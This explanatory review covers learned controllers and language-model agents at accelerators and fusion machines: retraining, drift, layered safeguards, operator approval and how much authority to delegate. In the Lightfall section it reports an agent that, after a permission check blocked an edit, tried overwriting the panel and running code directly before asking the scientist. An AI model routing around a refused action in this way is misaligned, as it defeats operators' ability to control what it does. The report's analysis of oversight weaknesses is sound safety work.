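The target was 40 kiloamperes (kA) with 0.5 kilojoules of stored energy. Under the existing plan, the plasma had disrupted with about 4 kilojoules left. The poor control in discharge 81635 came from a fault in TCV's older software, so retraining to improve the plasma model would not have fixed it.

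Retraining could address the cause of the vertical displacement event described earlier, in discharge 81751. The instability would have grown at a tolerable rate under the original plan, but the small error in the gap to the inner wall increased the rate about tenfold. Once training allowed for such errors, the new plan made the plasma shrink less, which probably kept it closer to the outer wall, where the metal helps slow vertical motion. In discharge 82875, similar errors barely affected the growth rate, even though the plasma was taller relative to its width.

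Retraining changed the basic strategy of the plans as well as their details. An early plan, like the existing one, held the plasma current steady at first to give the density time to fall. By discharge 82876, the plan lowered the current immediately. Someone who had approved the early plan would have had little reason to assume the later one was safe. As a safeguard, people could examine every new plan before the discharge.

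Before the final day, the team also recorded the model's predictions. This is a stricter test than fitting a model to results afterwards, because nobody can adjust the predictions after the discharge. It mattered most for the increase from 140 to 170 kA, since TCV had no ramp-down data for that condition. Even a modest increase can be risky. At JET, raising the current by about 15% had increased the share of discharges that disrupted from around 20% to around 50%.

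The energy and density in discharge 82878 followed the predictions closely. The largest errors came from poor control of the plasma's shape, and the plasma left its high-confinement state earlier than expected. The results of discharge 82877 were further from the predictions because some of the beam heating failed and a tearing mode was present at the start. The plasma still ended below the target current.

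Wang and colleagues compared the nine discharges in their experiment with the five earlier ones in similar conditions. Stored energy at the end was significantly lower in the nine, but the improvement in current was significant only when they left out the two discharges used to fix the software. They urge caution because the samples are small and the tokamak's condition changes over time. The team also changed the plan repeatedly, so the nine discharges don't measure the reliability of any one version. They tried the final version for 170 kA only twice.

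### Managing versions, drift and responsibility

In the TCV experiment, a small team could keep track of a few versions on its own, but a facility that runs dozens of learned programs for years would need a more formal system. Miceli and colleagues proposed one for Fermilab in March 2026. Every dataset would have an identifier and a record of how it was produced, and every trained model would be linked to its data, code, software environment and test results.

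Each release would be a package containing the model and separate scripts to prepare its inputs, send out its commands and monitor it. Developers would test the parts separately and together, and compare the model with a simple method that doesn't use machine learning. The departments that run the machine would have to sign off. Each program would have a primary and a secondary owner, who would maintain it and answer calls when something goes wrong.

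Changing a package's tag to "deployed" would start it automatically. Anyone allowed to change that tag could therefore change a controller, so the laboratory should restrict that permission. The planned control-room display would let staff pause and resume a model, and might include automatic retraining. If retraining is included, a retrained model should count as a new package and go through the same tests. Otherwise, staff could bypass approval with one click.

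Once a model is running, staff need to notice when it no longer fits the machine. In their 2025 review of continual learning, which means updating a model without losing what it has already learned, Rajput and colleagues distinguish two causes. Operators may change a setting, which the control system records, or something unmeasured may change, such as the condition of an ageing part. At SPEAR3, a storage ring in California, investigators found that drift in the beam's path correlated best with readings from an ambient temperature sensor.

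A monitoring program can compare new inputs with the training data, but inputs may shift without making the model any worse, which would lead to needless retraining. Measuring the model's errors is more direct, and fairly easy for a controller meant to hold a beam at a known position. It is much harder for a predictor that stops the beam because, as with false disruption alarms, no one can tell afterward whether the predicted fault would have happened.

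When performance does fall, the review recommends the following sequence:

1. Retrain the model on recent data.
2. Test it on both recent and older data.
3. Run it in shadow mode on live measurements.
4. Replace the old model only if the new one does better.

The older data matter because a neural network can get worse at an old task while learning a new one, which is called catastrophic forgetting. If an accelerator alternates between two kinds of beam and staff retrain its controller during a month with only one of them, the new version may do better all month and then fail when the other beam returns. Shadow mode would not reveal this in advance, because it tests the controller only under current conditions. It also cannot show how the machine would respond to the new controller's commands.

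Staff may also stop trusting the old model before the new one is ready, a period Rajput and colleagues call "ML downtime". The facility then needs another way to run the machine, such as a conventional controller or manual tuning.

Returning to an earlier version of a controller, known as rollback, may not restore the earlier behaviour. Suppose engineers recalibrate a position monitor so that its readings double, and then retrain the controller. If they later reload the old version, it will receive readings twice as large for the same errors and may overcorrect. The package therefore has to match the machine's calibration too. To check this, Fermilab's plan includes a short digital fingerprint of important settings that shows whether two measurements came from the same conditions.

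Most of this is not yet routine. Miceli and colleagues place most of Fermilab's present automation at level 1 or below on a scale from 0 to 4, where level 1 covers conventional feedback loops and fixed tuning scripts. The laboratory still uses at least five methods of time-stamping data, which makes it harder to assemble reliable training sets. Rajput and colleagues say that few learned programs for accelerators have been deployed and even fewer have stayed in long-term use. Current practice is more modest. At the Spallation Neutron Source, for example, engineers try out updates on a duplicate beam monitor.

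### Do fixed limits make retraining safe?

Changing a controller after approval arguably matters little if its limits stay the same. PACMAN on DIII-D, for example, clamps many commands regardless of which model's weights are loaded, so a new version has the same power and voltage limits as the old one.

This is true of individual commands, but two policies can behave very differently within the same limits. Suppose a beam's position error x, in millimetres, changes only when a magnet corrects it:

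x_(k+1) = x_k + u_k

A clamp limits each correction u to 1 millimetre in either direction. The approved policy sets u = −0.5x, where x is the beam's position error, so the error halves at each step. A retrained version sets u = −2.1x, which overshoots, so each error is 10% larger than the last and on the opposite side. Starting from an error of 0.1 millimetres, the beam swings about half a millimetre either way after 17 steps. The clamp then stops the swing from growing, but the beam never settles. Whether that is acceptable depends on the experiment.

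A clamp offers much less protection if the machine is unstable by itself. Suppose the error would grow by 20% at each step without correction:

x_(k+1) = 1.2x_k + u_k

Once the error exceeds 5 millimetres, it grows by more than 1 millimetre per step, and no permitted correction can bring it back down. The approved policy may never have let the error get that large, but a retrained policy could, even while keeping every correction within the clamp.

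A fixed limit can contribute to a failure, as the minimum beam power did in one of the tearing-avoidance discharges on DIII-D. Anzalone notes that existing accelerator deployments rely on reward penalties, resetting an attempt when it breaks a limit, or restricting commands, and that none formally guarantees safety. A learned model can predict that an action will stay within limits when it would break one on the real machine, so checking a retrained policy against a retrained model may miss an error that both share.

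If a laboratory would let an untrained policy run within the same limits, retraining is unlikely to do much harm, though it may still waste beam time. KARA did let an untrained policy run, because the kicker was weak and each attempt was short. Nobody would give an untrained policy command of every coil on TCV. Safety there depends partly on how the tested policy behaves, so a new version needs new tests even if every limit is unchanged. It would also make sense to start the new version with a shorter takeover window or tighter limits than the old one had been allowed, and to relax them as results come in.

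## Language-model agents and operator approval

Engineers can test a retrained policy before it controls the machine, because the network they test is the one that will run. A language-model agent writes a new script for almost every request, so a laboratory can test the agent on sample requests but can't test its future scripts in advance. Each script therefore needs to be checked after the agent writes it and before it reaches the machine. In the systems now in use, an operator does part of this checking by reading the proposal and approving or rejecting it.

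### From a request to a running script

Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues demonstrated the Advanced Light Source's agent, the Accelerator Assistant, on the facility's insertion devices, rows of magnets that make the electron beam emit X-rays. The adjustable gap between the rows affects both the X-rays and the beam. The physicists wanted to know whether the beam's vertical size depended on the direction a gap had last moved, which would be a form of hysteresis.

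The user asked the agent to find the largest and smallest gap of each device over the past three days, then sweep the device from largest to smallest and back while measuring the beam. The request specified 30 points, a five-second wait at each, and five measurements at a rate of five per second. The agent worked in stages:

1. It condensed the conversation into a short task and selected the tools it needed.
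2. It wrote a complete plan, including the results that each step would pass to later ones.
3. It converted "last three days" into exact dates.
4. It looked up the control-system names for phrases such as "ID gap" and "beam size", using a fixed set of search functions on a database of about 10,000 important process variables.
5. It retrieved the past gap values from the archive.
6. It wrote and ran three Python scripts. The first calculated the ranges, the second moved the devices and measured the beam, and the third drew the plots.

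For each script, the language model first described what the code should achieve, then defined the format of the results, and then wrote the code. Asking for the code in one step tends to produce brittle or overcomplicated scripts. The scripts ran in containers, isolated software environments that by default could read from the control system but not write to it. Only the second script needed write access, so only that script required operator approval.

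The database covers about 4% of the facility's more than 230,000 process variables. A short list makes the right name easier to find and keeps obscure settings out of the agent's searches. The list would be less useful for diagnosing a strange fault, which might show up only in a variable it omits.

### What one success can establish

Preparation took a few minutes instead of several hours, but the measurement still took about an hour. If "several" meant four, the whole job shrank from about five hours to a little over one. This is a large reduction, but much smaller than the hundredfold reduction that Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues report for preparation alone. They don't report timing an expert on the same task or say whether the few minutes include the time the operator spent reading the script.

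The paper describes one experiment and gives no success rate, so it does not show how reliably the agent carries out requests. An agent that fails 19 requests out of 20 could still succeed on a single attempt.

The physicists expected no hysteresis, and the plots showed none. The plots would also have shown none if the script had read a variable that didn't respond to the gaps. Nothing suggests that this happened, but a measurement with a known, visible effect would have been a harder test. To estimate the agent's reliability, a laboratory would have to run many requests with known answers, including some ambiguous ones where the agent should ask a question before acting.

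### Osprey and its four layers

The assistant runs on Osprey, a framework developed at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes an early version that had its own planning software and let users approve, edit or reject individual steps. By May 2026 the developers had replaced the planning software with a general-purpose coding agent, currently Anthropic's Claude Code. *Status of Osprey* (Hellert, Martino and colleagues) reports that each facility keeps control of the operator interface, the safety checks and the connections to hardware, and can change the language model with a single setting. Easy switching is convenient when new models appear every few weeks, but a new model may write a different script for the same request. Changing the model therefore calls for new tests, as retraining a controller does.

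*Safety Architectures for Agentic AI in High-Stakes Accelerator Control* (Hellert, 2026) divides the protection into four layers. The last column of the table below gives an example of what could still get past each one.

| Layer | What it does | What could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated code generation | The model only produces text, and has no direct access to the control system | A harmful script that looks ordinary |
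| Human approval | A person confirms a plan, a script or a single write | An error the person doesn't notice |
| Runtime validation | Software checks each write against a list of permitted channels, a range of values and a rate limit | A permitted value sent to the wrong permitted channel |
| Execution and network isolation | Scripts run in restricted environments, behind gateways to the control network | A bad command of a kind that the gateway allows |

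*Status of Osprey* also describes an automatic scan that blocks obviously unsafe code before a person sees it. These checks are in addition to the machine's own interlocks, which work the same way regardless of who or what wrote the script.

The three levels of approval help catch different mistakes. A plan is the best place to catch a misunderstood request, because it is short and in ordinary words. The code shows whether a loop runs in the right order and stops when it should. At the write level, the operator approves one value on one channel at each prompt.

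The *Architecture Overview* in Osprey's documentation gives an example of write-level approval. An operator asks for 0.5 amperes more in a steering magnet. The agent finds the magnet's process variable, reads a current of 1.2 amperes and proposes 1.7. Software checks that writing is enabled and that 1.7 is within limits, then asks the operator whether to write 1.7 A to SR03C:COR:H1:CURRENT. The prompt shows the new value but not the old one. If a feedback loop lowered the current to 0.9 amperes while the prompt was on the screen, approving the write would raise the current by 0.8 amperes instead of the requested 0.5, unless something compared the present and proposed values again just before the write.

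A facility can set approval for each tool to "always", "selective" or "skip". Under "selective", Claude decides whether an action needs approval. This weakens the second layer considerably, because a model that has misjudged an action may also misjudge whether a person should review it. The Advanced Light Source avoids this problem by requiring approval for every write. Osprey's older documentation page *Human Approval* used "selective" for settings that staff chose for each capability, so a laboratory that upgrades should check what its configuration now means.

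The layers also depend on one another. According to the documentation, the limit check before approval applies to single writes but not to scripts. The software that connects Osprey to the control system checks limits again and should catch a bad value from a script. That works only if scripts have no other route to the hardware, which the fourth layer is supposed to guarantee.

A group at the Advanced Photon Source (APS), an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory, recommends enforcing limits on agents in the control system itself. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) suggest a dedicated EPICS gateway for agents that is read-only by default and permits writes only to named process variables. Changing the agent's code or instructions would not lift that restriction. They would treat an agent as "a fallible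 operator rather than as a safety controller".

### Osprey at other facilities

In May 2026, Hellert, Martino and colleagues counted seven US Department of Energy accelerator facilities that had deployed Osprey. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI-boosted particle accelerator operations & design* and Berkeley Lab's *The Multi-Office Particle Accelerator Team* both give the number as eight. The team is a collaboration of national laboratories that began in 2025. Berkeley Lab also reports that fusion facilities and major observatories are adopting the Osprey framework.

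Agents described as deployed have very different amounts of authority. At the APS, most of the work is read-only. In one case, the agent searched two years of archived data to count how often each beam position monitor had dropped out of the orbit feedback, and identified the worst units for repair. In another, it looked for the source of a 60-hertz motion in the beam. It triggered a fast recording of the magnet power supplies and found one with a much stronger 60-hertz component than its neighbours. Staff then scheduled that supply for inspection. An error in either analysis could waste a technician's time, but it would not move the beam.

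Osprey has more influence at the Linac Coherent Light Source (LCLS), the X-ray laser at SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California. An operator asked for a tune-up in plain language, and the agent set up a conventional optimiser, using records of earlier runs to choose the algorithm, the variables and their ranges. *Status of Osprey* reports that the tuning substantially improved the intensity of the X-ray pulses, but doesn't give the size of the improvement or the number of trials. The agent made one set of choices and the optimiser then did the tuning, so an operator could check the ranges before the search began.

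Lamouchi, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *ILLUMINE, Agents, and the Path to Closed-Loop Control at LCLS* that staff at one LCLS instrument have tried agent tools during real operator shifts. They propose starting new methods in shadow operation at a test facility before moving to bounded control. Fermilab describes the collaboration's AI systems as still in the early stages of development. The public evidence fits that description, although *Toward a Fully Autonomous, AI-Native Particle Accelerator* (2026) already proposes accelerators that would run with minimal human intervention.

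### What approval has to mean

Operator approval is a safeguard only if the operator can refuse, the approval covers a specific command or script, and the software then runs only that command or script. Notifying the operator after the agent has acted doesn't meet these conditions, and neither does a general decision to trust the agent for the rest of the shift.

Du and colleagues add that an approval should specify its target, the change and the conditions under which it remains valid, and that software should check these again just before acting. A past approval stored in an agent's memory does not permit it to repeat the action. At a light source, a gap movement that is harmless during a study shift may ruin an experiment the next morning.

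Someone also has to decide which program asks the operator for approval. At the APS, a program called BAIT MCP lets agents operate beamline equipment through a queue that runs one operation at a time. It deliberately has no approval step, because its developers think approval belongs in the agent program, where the operator will see it. This avoids asking the operator twice, but if a laboratory connects an agent program that lacks the step, the equipment moves without review. A setting that made the queue refuse unapproved writes would be more robust, even if it made the software less tidy.

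Two approvals can also conflict even when each is reasonable on its own. If one operator approves a script that changes the beam's path while another approves a measurement that assumes a steady path, the results will be bad. Osprey at the APS doesn't yet arbitrate between agents that try to use the same part of the accelerator. Du and colleagues say this hasn't been a practical limitation while write access is so restricted, but they expect to need arbitration as use grows.

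### Sixty moves, one decision

In the insertion-device experiment, each device made about 60 moves, with 30 points in each direction. Each point took five seconds of waiting and about one second of measurement, so a device needed at least six minutes, plus the time its magnets took to move. If the devices moved one after another, at most ten could finish in an hour, so approval of the second script covered up to about 600 moves.

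Approving all 60 moves at once isn't necessarily a problem. The moves come from a loop with a start, an end, a number of steps and a delay, so an operator who understands the loop understands the moves. Asking for approval 60 times would probably be worse, because most people would soon start clicking without reading.

The operator needs to know some things that the code may not make obvious, including the actual range of the sweep. The agent calculated this range from archived data, so anyone who approved only the plan would have approved numbers that nobody had yet seen. A single false reading in the archive could have widened the sweep. It would be safer to ask for approval after the first script has run, and to show the largest and smallest gap for each device beside its permitted limits.

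The operator should also know what state the script will leave the machine in. The request was to go from maximum to minimum "and back", which ends at the maximum. A device that an experimenter had set somewhere in between would therefore finish at a different gap, unless the script recorded and restored the original. Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues don't say whether it did. The operator should know, too, what the script does if the beam disappears halfway through, and how to stop the script.

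A readable summary would help operators more than the code alone. Software could run the script against a simulated control system and list every channel it tries to change, with the first, last, lowest and highest value for each. The list for one device would fit on a line. It would have to come from the simulated run rather than the agent's description, because an agent that wrote the wrong loop might still describe the intended one.

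When a tested procedure already exists, it is simpler for the agent to run it. To measure the emittance of the APS injector's beam (roughly, how far its particles spread in position and angle), the agent chooses a configuration and starts an existing routine instead of writing the scan itself. The operator then has a few parameters to consider, and experts have already examined the program that will use them. Du and colleagues prefer this arrangement wherever such a routine exists. It gives up some of the appeal of agents, though, because they can also help with occasional tasks for which nobody has written a routine, such as the Advanced Light Source experiment.

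Some scripts' moves can't be listed in advance. On 19 May 2026, a scientist at another Advanced Light Source experiment asked an agent for an autonomous scan of a detector signal over two motors, each with a range from 0 to 5. The scan started with ten spread-out points. A statistical model then chose each new point based on the results so far, so nobody could have known the eleventh position beforehand. In a case like this, a person can approve only the boundaries and the method of choosing points, so every combination of motor positions within those boundaries has to be acceptable.

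### Lightfall: a wrong name and a refused edit

That scan ran on Lightfall, a control platform for beamlines. Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues (*Lightfall*, 2026) have been testing it since early 2026 at COSMIC-Scattering, an X-ray instrument at the Advanced Light Source. Lightfall's agent can run experiments and can also build new control panels while the program is in use.

Lightfall requires confirmation before it moves a motor farther than a configurable distance, and before drastic steps such as aborting a scan and resetting. Smaller moves need no confirmation, so a series of them could move a motor a long way without a prompt. Pandolfi and colleagues describe the controls as engineering controls that reduce mistakes, "not a primary safety mechanism". They leave protection to the motor controllers and independent hardware, which reject unsafe commands from anyone.

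Choosing the wrong channel is probably the most important error for a human reviewer to catch, because automatic checks accept any value within limits on a permitted device, even if it is the wrong device. An agent made this error in a Lightfall session on 4 May 2026. A scientist asked for a panel to control sample transfer between two vacuum chambers and named seven motions in everyday terms. The agent marked one of its matches as uncertain, but it also assigned "LL Z" to the wrong device without warning. The scientist corrected both after seeing the panel.

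An agent's expression of doubt is therefore useful but can't be the only prompt for a check. The scientist knew the equipment and could see the result on the screen, and a mislabelled panel does nothing until somebody presses a button. If a script started moving motors on approval, the operator would have to spot the same mistake beforehand in a list of names like LS_LLHTA. The chance of an error also grows with the length of the request. If an agent identified each channel correctly 98% of the time, independently, it would get all the channels in a ten-channel script right only about 82% of the time.

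Later in the session, the agent tried to rename a label on a screen, and a permission check blocked the edit. It then tried to make the change first by overwriting the whole panel and then by running code directly. It stopped and asked the scientist what to do only after checks had blocked those attempts too. Pandolfi and colleagues rightly regard this as the protection working, and only a label was at stake. But the persistence that helps an agent work around a missing file becomes a problem when its action has been refused. If an operator rejects a magnet change, the rejection has to cover every route to that magnet, including a script or a second agent.

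The evidence from Lightfall is informal. The team collected 10 to 20 requests for panels, with a developer present to step in, and reported no error rate. Pandolfi and colleagues say they still lack a policy, tested against deliberately difficult prompts, for when the agent may act unattended.

### Time, habit and skill

Approval depends on a person reading carefully at a moment when there may be good reasons to hurry. Review takes up more of the time saved on some tasks than on others. Even with a half-hour review, the agent would have saved hours of preparation for the insertion-device sweep. Setting up an optimiser at LCLS by hand takes up to 15 minutes, so a ten-minute review would use up most of the time saved, and operators would be tempted to skip it. They would be even more tempted during a fault, with dozens of experiments waiting for the beam.

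Habit may weaken operators' review of scripts more than haste does. Suppose operators review 500 scripts a year and one in 50, or ten in total, contains a harmful error. If they catch 90% of these, one gets through. If months of good scripts lead them to skim and they catch only half, five get through. A better agent makes fewer errors, but operators are then less likely to expect one. If only one script in 500 is harmful, an operator might work for a year without seeing one.

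Research on automation supports this concern, although little of it comes from accelerators. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied industrial process control, argued in 1983 that automation leaves people to watch for rare failures, which they do badly, while the skills they would need to take over fade from lack of use. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that people monitor automation less well when they have other tasks to do at the same time. This was true of experts as well as beginners, and practice alone didn't fix it. An operator who approves scripts while running a shift has to divide attention in a similar way.

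There is also evidence that adding a person doesn't automatically improve a decision. KMWorld's *Humans in Loops Flows and Dialogues*, a trade magazine column, cites a review in which AI detected fake hotel reviews better alone than with human help, and a study in which adding doctors did not make an AI's diagnoses more accurate. Neither task is much like running an accelerator, where an operator often has information that the agent lacks, such as a phone call from a beamline, and can reject a script without having to write a better one. But the findings undermine the idea that human approval is useful regardless of what the person knows.

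*Humans in the loop* (Sundermier, 2025) reports that a SLAC team studied operators' expertise by analysing 14 years of electronic logs, recording operators' screens and actions during tuning, and then asking them to explain their decisions. Experts were better than novices at prioritising and ordering subtasks. Operators also used simple, robust methods to handle rare situations, where AI has few examples to learn from. Wan-Lin Hu, one of the researchers, stressed that operators were also coordinating with colleagues and adapting as they went, so a recording of their clicks would miss much of the work.

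The study suggests that a good reviewer needs to understand the order of a plan's steps, which is where experts and novices differed, but it didn't test whether operators catch an agent's mistakes. SLAC's operators traditionally learned this ordering through practice and from colleagues. If an agent writes every plan, new operators will get less of that practice, and in ten years the people approving plans may never have made one. Jane Shtalenkova, an operations specialist on the team, is using the findings to improve training. A laboratory could also have trainees write their own plan before they see the agent's, or reserve some routine jobs for manual work. This would take time, but it would keep people able to run the machine when the agent or its network connection is down.

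SLAC's operators have begun to use some AI tools. Ripman (2026), in *Practical Requirements for AI in Accelerator Operations*, announced a talk on what they had learned, including where the tools fall short and what operators would need to become confident in them. When operators decide whether to approve an agent's action, their confidence should match the agent's record on that kind of task.

People can rely too heavily on old logbook entries and familiar explanations, as well as on agents. At Fermilab, Osprey compared a past explanation of a problem with live readings and found within minutes that it didn't fit the machine's present configuration. Accelerator experts confirmed the mismatch. A hurried operator might have accepted the old explanation, so an agent's check can sometimes be more careful than a person's.

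### The record that an agent leaves

Supporters of agents can reply that ordinary practice doesn't meet the standard being applied to approval. A physicist who writes a script by hand may run it without anyone else reading it, and may keep it in a personal folder with no record of when it ran or with what settings. By contrast, every run of the Accelerator Assistant produces logs, results and a notebook containing the code. Lightfall records each action, its parameters and the person whose session triggered it, and stores each panel change as a separate version that staff can reverse.

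If a magnet turns out to have the wrong setting, staff can search for the script that last changed it. They can also reuse procedures that worked. After an expert at the APS checked the survey of failing position monitors, the team packaged the procedure so that anyone could repeat it on request. The second use needs much less review than the first, provided the laboratory keeps the approved version fixed.

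However, physicists understand a script better when they write it by hand. A physicist who spends four hours on one has thought about every line, has probably noticed that the gaps need to return to their starting values, and will recognise a strange reading. An operator who approves an agent's script after two minutes has a better record of the program, but nobody present fully understands it. Records are also most useful for errors that people can reverse, and they help little after a sweep has ruined an experiment.

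A log entry that reads "approved" also doesn't show what the operator looked at. Laboratories could fairly easily test whether operators check the scripts by putting some with deliberate errors, such as a neighbouring magnet's name or a missing final step, into a training simulator and counting how many the operators reject. They could also publish how often operators edit or refuse real proposals. Neither the Advanced Light Source paper nor *Status of Osprey* reports this. The planted errors would still be needed, because approval of every one of several hundred scripts could mean either that the agent is excellent or that the operators have stopped reading.

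## How much authority to delegate

If operators might stop reading the scripts they approve, a laboratory can give the agent less to do, or let it act alone within limits and check it some other way. People who build these systems have argued for both, with proposals ranging from accelerators run almost entirely by AI to learning programs that never command a live machine.

### An accelerator designed for AI

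Chris Tennant of Jefferson Lab in Virginia argues for the most delegation in *Toward a Fully Autonomous, AI-Native Particle Accelerator*. Tennant expects future accelerators to stretch human operators to their limits, because the machines may have millions of sensor channels and thousands of components that must work together. In Tennant's view, adding AI to control rooms built for people would help only up to a point, so new machines should be designed for AI operation from the start. Designers would ask whether the AI could fix each subsystem or work around it if it failed at 3 a.m. They would place sensors so that software can diagnose faults, and include spare modules that it can switch to and robots for repairs.

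People would set goals, such as giving one experimental hall priority for 48 hours, and the AI would choose the settings. If it could not confidently choose a response to a cooling fault, for example, it would prompt people to choose between cutting beam power by 20% and shutting down the affected module. Machine protection would stay active, and conventional control would take over if the AI failed. Tennant estimates that full autonomy is at least ten years away.

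Complexity is a good reason to have software monitor a machine, since nobody can watch a million channels, but the software can report what it finds without having permission to act. It needs that permission only when responses must be faster or more frequent than people can manage. If a machine is too complicated for operators to run, supervisors will also struggle to judge whether the AI is running it well. Tennant acknowledges that nobody yet knows what would count as adequate testing for an AI that controls a billion-dollar facility.

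### A user's permissions and no more

In January 2026, 100 people from eight US Department of Energy facilities and two allied ones met in Berkeley to discuss language-model agents. *Agentic AI for User Facilities* (Hellert, Abramov and colleagues, 2026) reports a consensus that agents should recommend actions and people should approve any with serious consequences. By default, an agent could read data but not change settings. It would have only some of its user's permissions, and only during that user's time on the machine.

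The workshop's reasons are practical. Accelerators are expensive, long-lived and mostly one of a kind, so mistakes are costly and staff want proof of reliability before they give up control. Much of the immediate benefit comes from finding old records and diagnosing faults, neither of which requires write access. Laboratories already have rules about what each user may do, so they don't have to create a separate system for AI.

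However, those rules are based on the pace at which a person works. A scientist with permission to move a motor might move it a hundred times in a day, while an agent could do so in minutes. Delegated permissions therefore also need limits on rate and total movement. The workshop also raised the problem of visitors with little training who work outside normal hours. Such a visitor may have permission to approve a command but not know enough to judge it.

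### Language models as assistants

Fermilab's guidance is stricter about language models. Miceli and colleagues would treat all their output as suggestions that people must check and test, and would require peer review for any code the models write. They want staff to use the models as supportive tools, not as autonomous agents, which they think would preserve reliability and accountability.

This guidance doesn't cover all machine learning. The same memo describes higher-level actions that "can and should be automated", and lists possible programs to steer beams, adjust their focusing and match their timing between rings. The distinction is reasonable because engineers can test a tuning program in advance but can't test scripts that an agent hasn't written yet.

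It is harder to maintain when a language model chooses the ranges for a conventional optimiser, as at LCLS. Unless someone checks those ranges, the model has more influence over the beam than the word "assistant" implies. Strict limits on agents also mean that staff will keep spending time on routine work that an agent might do well.

### Learning before the discharge

A tokamak can also benefit from reinforcement learning without running a learned policy during the discharge. *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs* (Wang, So and colleagues, 2024) makes this case for ITER and for SPARC, a tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building. These machines need to succeed with few discharges and very few disruptions, whereas a learned policy usually needs some trial and error before it works on real equipment.

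The team fitted a model of the plasma to 336 simulated ramp-downs from SPARC's planned current of 8.7 million amperes. They then trained a policy to bring the current below 2 million amperes by choosing how quickly to change the current, heating and plasma shape, and how much fuel to add. The policy takes the limits on eight quantities, such as density, as inputs, so if operators learn that a limit is too loose, they can tighten it and get a new plan within seconds, without retraining.

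Running the policy in simulators with different physics assumptions produces a library of plans. People can examine each one and test it in a more accurate simulator before programming it into the tokamak. The later ramp-down trials on TCV also used plans prepared in advance, which suggests the approach can work on a real machine.

A fixed plan can't respond to surprises, and the SPARC study offers evidence of this. The team used a separate search method to find one plan that would work across many variations of the physics. In a different simulator, that plan went well over the limit on internal inductance. Internal inductance rises as the current concentrates near the plasma's centre, and higher values make vertical control harder. A policy running live in the same simulator mostly stayed within the limit. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the plan and the policy came from different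 training methods. Replaying the policy's own commands as a fixed plan would better show the value of live corrections.

With a library of plans, someone or something must also choose which plan to use when a fault occurs during the discharge. Five levels of current, four heating failures and three ranges of density would make 60 combinations. Engineers could write a readable table for choosing among the plans, but a wrong measurement could still lead to the wrong choice.

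Servan-Schreiber and Lacaze share this concern and call standard machine-learning deployment "untenable" in safety-critical settings, citing hard real-time deadlines, formally verified interlocks and the need to trace decisions for regulators. Yet their architecture keeps a learned model connected to the plant, and they would let it progress from advice to supervised and then autonomous operation as evidence accumulated. Their objection to standard deployment therefore doesn't support a ban on learning in live control.

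A simpler model may also be enough. Chen, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Regulation Compliant AI for Fusion*, expect opaque AI to have trouble meeting regulations. On DIII-D, they used an interpretable linear controller to regulate detachment, a state in which the exhaust plasma cools before it reaches the wall. The controller kept detachment within 2% of its target on average.

### Permanent limits or first steps

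These positions are closer than they look. Tennant also co-wrote the workshop report, and Hayden Hoschouer of Fermilab co-wrote both that report and Fermilab's memo. *Towards Agentic AI on Particle Accelerators* (Sulc, Hellert and colleagues, 2024) proposes that agents begin by monitoring and making suggestions, then take limited control of non-critical systems. At the European XFEL, for instance, an agent might first recommend settings for the feedback loops that stabilise the beam, and later run all of those loops. Someone who supports read-only access today may therefore see it as a first step.

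Whether operators can keep approving every command individually depends partly on how many commands there are. Suppose an agent proposes one change a minute and an operator needs 30 seconds to check each. One agent takes up half the operator's time, and two take up all of it. Above that rate, people have to approve something larger than a single change, such as a range of settings, a procedure or a plan.

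A ramp-down plan is probably the easiest of these to approve, because an engineer can spend a day checking one that the machine will use many times. Tennant's supervisors would approve a goal, which is much harder to check. "Give this hall priority for 48 hours" permits more settings than anyone can examine, so the laboratory has to trust its limits and the AI's past performance.

### Hazards that nobody listed

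Tennant, the workshop participants and Sulc and colleagues would all keep machine protection independent of the AI, but they differ in how heavily they would rely on that protection. An interlock that faces 10 demands a year and fails once in every 1,000 will miss a dangerous event about once a century. If a new controller raises the demands to 100 a year, the interlock will miss one about once a decade. Interlocks will not stop any occurrence of a hazard that none of them covers.

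Tennant's plan could make such gaps more common. AI would help design the accelerator and might choose combinations of components that physicists would never have considered, so protection engineers would have less experience of similar machines to draw on. Tennant would use a digital twin, a detailed simulation that runs alongside the machine, to test rare faults and proposed actions. These tests should find some hazards early, but the simulation contains only the physics that its builders included. A new design would still need a long period at low power, with wide margins, before its AI had much freedom.

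An AI that monitors every pump and power supply may detect a slow failure that a tired operator would miss. That is a good reason to monitor more widely and to let software reduce power on its own. The case for letting it raise power or try new settings is weaker, because those actions are more likely to put the machine in conditions that nobody has analysed.

### From research machines to power plants

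According to Hellert and colleagues, the safety frameworks that accelerators have developed for agents "transfer directly" to small nuclear reactors, electricity grids and national security. Some methods probably do, including read-only access by default and separate protection. But stopping an accelerator's beam usually removes the danger, an advantage the other systems lack.

A fission reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down and needs engineered cooling to remove it. Shutting down an electricity grid causes a blackout. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains in its proposed rule, *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026), that fusion reactions, by contrast, stop by themselves when control fails and that the remaining heat should not require emergency cooling. A control failure is therefore much less dangerous to the public than a comparable failure in a fission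 reactor, but it may still leave the owner with a badly damaged machine.

Wang and colleagues warn that an unmitigated disruption could stop ARC, a design for a pilot power plant, for months or longer. Suppose each such disruption prevents three months of electricity production, and a learned controller raises output by 5%. Over five years, the extra output would equal three months of production, so one additional disruption in that time would cancel the gain. On TCV, by contrast, losing a plasma mostly means that the team has to try again.

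A power plant shouldn't always prefer conventional control. If a learned controller prevented more disruptions than it caused, refusing to use it would also lead to equipment damage. Results from research machines can show that such a controller is possible, but they can't establish how often it would fail on a larger machine with a different plasma.

### What regulators and standards require

The NRC proposes to license fusion machines under its existing rules for radioactive material. A 2024 US law, the ADVANCE Act, classes these machines as a kind of particle accelerator. Applicants would have to meet radiation dose limits and have an emergency plan if an accident could expose someone off the site to more than 10 millisieverts. They would choose their own safety measures. Neither the proposal's list of major provisions nor its discussion of scope mentions learned controllers, but the NRC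 could ask for information about one and attach conditions to a licence.

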